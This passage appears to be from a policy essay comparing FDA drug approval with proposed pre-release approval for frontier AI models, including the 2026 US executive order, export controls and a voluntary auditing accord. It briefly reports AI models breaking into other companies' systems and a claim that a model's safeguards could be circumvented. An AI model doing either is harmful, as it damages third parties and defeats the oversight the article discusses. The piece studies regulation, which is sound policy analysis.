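They see two main obstacles. The first is enforcing strict testing and stopping companies from developing or releasing models without permission. The second, which they consider perhaps more important, is that AI has no established indicators of catastrophic risk, whereas drug regulators work with large samples and well-defined risks.

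Enforcement looks like an easier problem than defining the risks, at least for the next few years. A handful of companies make the most capable models, and a government could send inspectors to their offices. More inspectors would not help much with ill-defined risks, because they would still need to know what to measure.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. American drug regulation began in 1906 without a veto over ordinary medicines and took most of a century to reach its present form. Lighter rules for AI, such as duties to register models and report incidents, could similarly teach regulators what to look for. They acknowledge a serious weakness in this gradual approach, because the worst harms might come first and be hard to recover from. An American veto also would not bind foreign developers, though Carpenter and Ezell note that European drug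 regulation, once laxer, moved towards the American standard.

### What delay has cost patients

Economists have argued for half a century that FDA's caution kills people. In 1973 Sam Peltzman found that companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the 1962 amendments, but only about 16 a year afterwards. He estimated that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drug sales. In 1985 Dale Gieringer estimated that delay caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths a decade, while FDA's extra strictness compared with foreign regulators saved 5,000 to 10,000 lives.

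Critics of Peltzman replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and also fell in countries that had not changed their laws. Many of the older drugs turned out not to work, so some of the drugs that never reached the market probably would not have helped patients.

Estimates of lives lost also depend heavily on which drugs people choose as examples. William Wardell, who popularized the term "drug lag", estimated that practolol, a beta blocker used in Britain for heart conditions, could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then discovered that it damaged some patients' eyes and caused dangerous scarring in the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. But Wardell was right about beta blockers as a group. Others did prevent deaths after heart attacks, and American patients waited years for them.

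A staff shortage caused some of the delay. In 1992 Congress let FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for committing to review deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 had been lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. The legal standard had not changed, so patients gained without FDA giving up its veto. But also in 2008, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later.

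FDA officials also have an incentive to be too careful. If they approve a dangerous drug, newspapers will report the victims' names, but most people who die because a good drug was delayed will never know that it could have saved them. Few officials have become famous for approving a drug quickly, while Frances Kelsey became a national hero for keeping thalidomide off the market.

An AI regulator would face the same pressure, though its delays should be much shorter because most tests of a model take far less time than drug trials. Even a short delay could still do serious harm if the model is good at finding security flaws and criminals are about to get something similar. FDA partly addresses this problem by letting seriously ill patients with no other option request unapproved drugs, and it grants nearly all of these requests. An AI regulator could likewise allow a limited release, like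 that of Claude Mythos Preview, while it decided whether to approve the model for everyone else.

### Large companies and political pressure

A $50 million testing programme would cost a company with $50 billion in sales 0.1% of its yearly revenue, but it would bankrupt many start-ups. Small drug companies often deal with this by selling a promising drug to a large company before the expensive final trials, and AI start-ups might do the same. The largest companies would then face less competition, and might come to support the regulator.

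This objection is awkward for supporters of a veto, because a concentrated industry is also easier to regulate. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may depend partly on an industry having only a few large firms. A government can exempt small developers by requiring approval only for models trained with a lot of computing power. But that exemption becomes less safe as researchers find ways to build more capable models with less computing power.

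The power to refuse a product can also serve political ends. In December 2003 the FDA's advisers voted 23 to 4 in favour of selling the emergency contraceptive Plan B without a prescription. The agency's leaders refused to allow this the following year. In 2011, when the FDA was ready to remove the remaining age limit, the health secretary overruled it. A federal judge concluded in 2013 that the secretary's decision had been politically motivated and ordered the agency to lift the restriction.

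The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects the same problem to be worse with AI. A government could use an approval system to punish companies it dislikes and, because chatbots produce speech, to influence what they tell people. This is a strong reason to limit the grounds on which a regulator may refuse a model. But formal procedures also matter, as the Plan B case shows. The judge could overturn the decision because the law had set a standard and the officials had recorded their reasons.

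### Two detailed proposals

In Stein and Dunlop's proposal for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a central body would regulate foundation models and existing regulators would oversee applications. Developers would bear the burden of proof and have to pass several approval gates. The regulator would examine the main safety evidence directly instead of relying on the company's summary. Industry fees would pay for this, as drug company fees now pay for much of the FDA's drug review.

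Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a system based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. The system would apply to any model that a company planned to train with more than a set amount of computing.

1. Before training, the company describes the model, its timetable, the abilities it expects the model to gain and its security measures. It can't start without authorisation.
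2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides draw up a list of requirements that the model must meet before release. The company plans an experiment for each one.
3. After training, the company runs the experiments, and the regulator checks whether the results meet the requirements.
4. If they do, the regulator issues a "deployment card" stating the conditions under which the company may release the model and what it must do afterwards.

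The main advantage over the drug system is the early start, which would help with theft and with harm from models still in development. Agreeing on requirements separately for each model would also let the regulator respond to new dangers without waiting for a new law.

Salvador acknowledges several difficulties. A company might secretly use an uncertified model internally. Nobody yet has a complete list of requirements that would guarantee a model is ready for release, or reliable experiments to test each one. The amount of computing used in training may be a poor guide to which models are dangerous, and the approval process could slow American companies. He therefore wants governments and researchers to start now on better tests, a definition of readiness and ways to detect large training runs, so that approval would be feasible later.

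He cites the FAA's record as grounds for optimism, with only two deaths on American commercial flights between 2010 and 2024. That figure leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, because foreign airlines operated the planes. Flight-control software contributed to both crashes, and the FAA had certified the plane after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees. An AI regulator with too few experts would be tempted to leave much of its checking to the developers' employees.

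### What the United States did in 2026

American officials came close to proposing an FDA for AI this spring. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug". Hinton made a similar proposal five months later.

President Trump was due to sign an executive order later that month but called off the ceremony. He signed a revised order on 2 June, less than two weeks later (O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). Trump had worried that the earlier draft might slow American companies in their race with China, and the revision cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026).

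The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

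The order's early, restricted access resembles a Phase I trial, but the order has no equivalent of an approval decision. Companies can decline to take part, and a model doesn't have to meet any standard at the end of the 30 days. One section rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing or "preclearance". FDA also publishes what it expects of companies, whereas the cyber benchmark is secret, and officials share its results with developers only "as appropriate".

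An article in Just Security defended part of the order in the week Trump signed it. Many harms from AI are hard to measure, but whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw can be tested fairly objectively, so a regulator could base a legal threshold on such a test. The article's main complaint is that the order leaves participation voluntary, because a voluntary review can't compel a reckless company to take part or stop a participating company from withdrawing.

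This is a good argument for starting with cybersecurity. But testing what a model can do would only show which models need a decision. To make that decision, the regulator would also have to judge whether the developer's safeguards will keep criminals from using those abilities, which is much harder to measure.

According to the Cato Institute, the White House used export controls against Anthropic after the company decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models and another private company claimed that people could get around Fable's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for weeks, and Fable came back with tighter limits. OpenAI delayed the release of ChatGPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

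Cato calls the result a "licensing system in disguise". By its account, Anthropic had tested the model with officials and understood that they considered it safe. The government then justified the controls with verbal evidence instead of an expert report, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get them lifted. Cato opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but it considers this arrangement worse in some ways, because the FDA must give technical reasons and a company can challenge them.

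The episode shows that the American government can stop a release. The government had something close to a veto, but without the required tests and published standard that make the FDA's decisions predictable. A company that doesn't know what would count as safe has little reason to run more tests, and may gain more by hiring lobbyists. Cato and Just Security disagree about how much regulation AI needs, but both object to relying on informal pressure. Cato wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and includes checks on the officials who apply it.

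The administration finished its framework for the voluntary reviews in the summer and kept it private. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics warned Washington might be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. This secrecy loses much of the benefit that AI Now sees in drug approval, because outside researchers can't learn from tests or standards they never see.

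By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the heads or founders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and with OpenAI's president. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether those controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into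 law. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the draft, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start'*).

Supporters can say that the accord got six rivals to accept outside checks within a day, which no bill in Congress had done. One engineering professor told Rugaber and colleagues that it also left room for innovation. Others objected to trusting companies to police themselves, and noted that the companies had already promised or begun some of these measures.

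The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

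Outside auditors could find real problems, particularly if they get the kind of access that evaluators working inside Anthropic now have. Their position is closer to that of a company's accountants, whom the company also chooses and pays, than to FDA's. That arrangement failed at Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after its auditor had approved misleading accounts. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Those auditors also apply accounting standards that the companies did not write.

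The AI auditors will have no public standard to apply and no public body to check their work. They will mainly assess whether a company's controls work as intended, and each company will set its own minimum standards for those controls. If an auditor decides that a company's controls are failing, the accord still allows the company to release its next model.
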